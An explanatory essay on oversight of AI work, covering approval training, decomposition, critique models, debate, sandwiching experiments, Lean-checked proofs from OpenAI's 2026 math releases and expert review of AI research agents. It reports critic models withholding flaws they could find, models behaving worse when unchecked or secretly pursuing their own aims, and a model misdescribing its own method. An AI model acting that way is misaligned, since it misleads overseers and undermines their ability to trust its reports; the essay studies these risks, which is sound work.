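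Suppose a question is too hard for a model, so that all its answers are wrong. One in ten is persuasive and the rest are clumsy. Raters approve 80% of the persuasive answers and 20% of the clumsy ones, or 26% overall. If training rewards approval until persuasive answers make up half of the total, raters will approve 50%, even though every answer is still wrong.

Training a model on raters' approval makes right answers more common when raters can recognise them, but does harm when right and wrong answers look alike to them. Raters then approve an answer if they can easily imagine sound reasoning behind it, so training favours text that makes readers imagine sound reasoning, whatever computation produced it. A detailed, orderly argument from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to write one without knowing the subject. Training for approval makes such an argument weaker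 evidence when it comes from a model.

### Splitting the work into parts

Someone who can't judge a long piece of work may be able to judge small parts of it. In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea, called decomposition, to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. A rater checking one step only had to read a short text.

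About 5% of the finished summaries matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many of the others read more like lists of events. The method is prone to this because a rater who sees one passage at a time can't tell that a remark in the second chapter explains a murder in the twentieth. A partial summary may therefore look fine to the rater even though it leaves out that remark.

Dividing the work also increases the number of false alarms. If checkers wrongly object to 2% of sound steps, they will raise about four objections to a perfect 200-step argument. Somebody then has to settle those objections, which may take the expertise that the checkers lacked.

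### Critiques and debate

A rater can also ask a model to find faults in the work. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Critiques help because checking a reported fault is often much easier than finding it. The company's staff can't assess a legal opinion, but if they read in a critique that the opinion misquotes a statute, they can look up the statute.

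Critiques are less useful when the rater can't check them. She then has to judge both the output and the critique by how they sound, and the developer may have trained the critic to win approval too. A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it has the knowledge to find. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this even in large models.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. The opponent can attack the weakest point in an argument, so the judge has to settle only that point.

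The best-known debate experiments use the same collection of passages and questions as the first of Wen and colleagues' tasks. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, only the debaters could read the passage, but software showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. A 2023 study by Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer.

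Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Training for persuasion made Wen and colleagues' raters, who heard only one side, less accurate. The results may differ because a debater's opponent can quote evidence that the debater left out, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Debate doesn't always help. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both answers and a short time to search the passage, and the arguments did not improve their accuracy.

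All these judges could have understood the passage if they had read it properly, so a genuine quotation could supply the information they lacked. But quotations don't give someone the understanding needed to follow an argument in advanced physics. For this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI systems for AI safety research, doubts that decomposition and debate will work for very difficult material. He gives the example of a huge team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. They would be badly placed to do it even if someone split the task into many parts and let them listen to AI systems debating it. He is more hopeful about using such methods on work that is no better than the best human experts could produce.

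### Scoring assisted raters against experts

An evaluator can test any of these methods on questions that experts can answer. Non-experts use the method to judge the model's work without expert help, and the evaluator then compares their verdicts with those of the experts. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple form of assistance, in which people discussed questions with an unreliable chatbot before answering. The questions came from MMLU and the collection of long passages. People did substantially better with the chatbot than either they or the chatbot did alone.

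An evaluator needs to compare people who have a model's help with both people who don't and the model alone. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions after reading the model's explanation. Those who read GPT-3.5's explanations got 51% right, compared with about 35% for people without special knowledge on similar questions and 52% for GPT-3.5 alone. The explanations seem to have helped, but participants did no better than the model. Most participants agreed with the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

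These people read one fixed explanation, while Bowman and colleagues' participants could ask follow-up questions, which may be why those participants did better than the model. The evaluator should score raters separately on the answers the model got wrong, because a rater who accepts every answer will match the model's accuracy without catching any errors.

A method that passes has worked on questions experts can answer. If the company then uses the method on questions nobody can answer, it is assuming that non-experts will notice errors there as easily. The evaluator can check for a warning sign by sorting her test questions by difficulty. If assisted raters catch 80% of the errors on the easiest questions but only 40% on the hardest, she shouldn't expect them to do well on even harder questions.

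### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can take over part of the judgement, and a large recent release gives an idea of how much it leaves for people to do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model was given about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, a version that Lean can check.

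This was a change from an earlier release of ten results. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared those manuscripts with the model, which then formalised every argument.

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that is a minimum error rate, since experts can't have read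 more than a small part of the collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

The quality of the writing is also a poor guide here. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is usually reasonable, because people who write badly about mathematics usually haven't solved famous problems, but it is less reasonable when the texts come from a system that may write badly and still be right.

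When a theorem has a complete Lean proof, people don't need to judge the reasoning behind it by how convincing it seems. The theorem follows from its assumptions, whatever kind of system wrote the proof. But the mathematician Klainerman (2026) warns in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* against treating the label "Lean-verified" as conclusive. People still have to check which statement was formalised, what it assumes, whether the proof is complete, and whether all this matches the claim the developer announced.

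His example is a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One of the most famous problems in mathematics asks whether their solutions always remain well behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that they don't. Klainerman objects that the proof concerns a fluid driven by a specially designed outside force, which he considers a far more questionable case than a fluid without one. Lean can confirm a theorem about either case, but it can't determine which case mathematicians wanted to know about.

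The written paper is a separate matter from the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1$$

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, was given a wrong proof of a true claim and asked to write that argument in the proof assistant Lean. The proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct one is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. GPT-6 Astra wrote a correct proof using the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

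Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. A lemma in OpenAI's paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of one function to control $m$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses $m+5$. The Lean version therefore proves slightly less than the lemma claims. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about this lemma, it identified the discrepancy in under four minutes and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code. This critique was useful because the researchers could look up both places and compare them.

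They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a similarly misleading explanation when it added 36 and 59 correctly but described a method it hadn't used.

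Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, so two people can still compare one lemma with its Lean version and agree on whether they match. A more ordinary limit is that formalisation doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

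Another claim has no public proof or Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that in late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outsiders can only consider who is making the claim and how well similar claims have held up.

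### When a track record carries over

Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by examining its contents or by considering who wrote it and how. Carlsmith's "process" includes the computation that produced an output, the system that ran it, and how the developer made that system.

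People usually judge work partly by checking it and partly by trusting whoever produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper checks what she can, and for the rest she relies on knowing that the colleague is competent and wants to get things right. Carlsmith points out that this is harder to know about an AI system. Without that knowledge, people have to examine the system's output more strictly than they would a colleague's. Scientists' success at judging each other's work is therefore a poor guide to how well they will judge work by AI systems.

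Process-focused evaluation depends on how a system generalises from work that people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith expects behavioural experiments and examination of a system's internals to provide useful evidence about this. He is fairly optimistic about research that can be tested by experiment or formal methods, because people have a good record of judging it. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and some theoretical work on AI safety, where people can only think and argue, and often keep disagreeing. He proposes having AI systems do a great deal of testable research first, and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

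A system's good record on checkable tasks supports trusting it on other tasks only if checkability did not affect its performance. But training with checkable rewards improves a model's performance on tasks that have such rewards, and may do little for others. A system that can recognise when people will check its work may also behave worse when they won't. Carlsmith is especially concerned about models that secretly pursue their own aims, since such a model could behave well on all the checkable tasks.

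The record may also be selective. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

The formalised manuscripts are a tempting track record for the rest, but they may be a biased one. Suppose that 5% of the main results are false. None of these can have a correct Lean proof of the statement as claimed, so they must all be among the 58% without one. The rate of false results in that group would then be

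$$\frac{5}{58} \approx 8.6\%$$

while the rate among the formalised results is zero. The perfect record of the formalised results would reveal nothing about this.

An evaluator who doesn't understand the mathematics can still avoid the bias by having specialists check a random sample of the work she wants to trust. If they checked 30 of the unformalised results and found no errors, she could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of all the unformalised results are wrong, assuming that the specialists don't miss errors.

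### Expert review of research by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents' work reviewed by people who knew the exact question as well as anyone could. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use and access to processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

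This design has two advantages. The agents couldn't have memorised the answers or looked them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and each time they disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They had debugged the machines, run hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer called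 "a huge leap".

A record of success on engineering tasks would therefore have been a poor reason to trust these agents with a research question. Engineering problems have an outcome that the agent can see, such as a program that runs, but no such outcome shows whether a weak experiment justifies giving up an idea, so the agent has to use judgement.

Before the experiment, twelve collaborators who study or evaluate AI for a living predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

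The study also tested AI critiques under realistic conditions, because the agents had to get other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the research. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

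This doesn't show that the AI reviewer was good at recognising quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. To test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, someone would have to give it good papers as well, such as the two that the human researchers wrote.

The human reviews have a similar weakness. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One called the agent's choices "bizarre, and hard to understand", but a person might say that of any unfamiliar approach, good or bad. An expert who has worked out one answer may be more likely than anyone else to judge another by how much it differs from her own. The more specific objections, such as that a general conclusion was drawn from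 a few failed tests, are better evidence because they don't depend on how the reviewer would have done the work.

Two papers are also a very small sample, and the results may not apply to newer models. Repeating one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the failures weren't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, but each review takes an expert days. Even at two days each, a mathematician would need more than five years of full-time work to read the 719 manuscripts left in OpenAI's October release.
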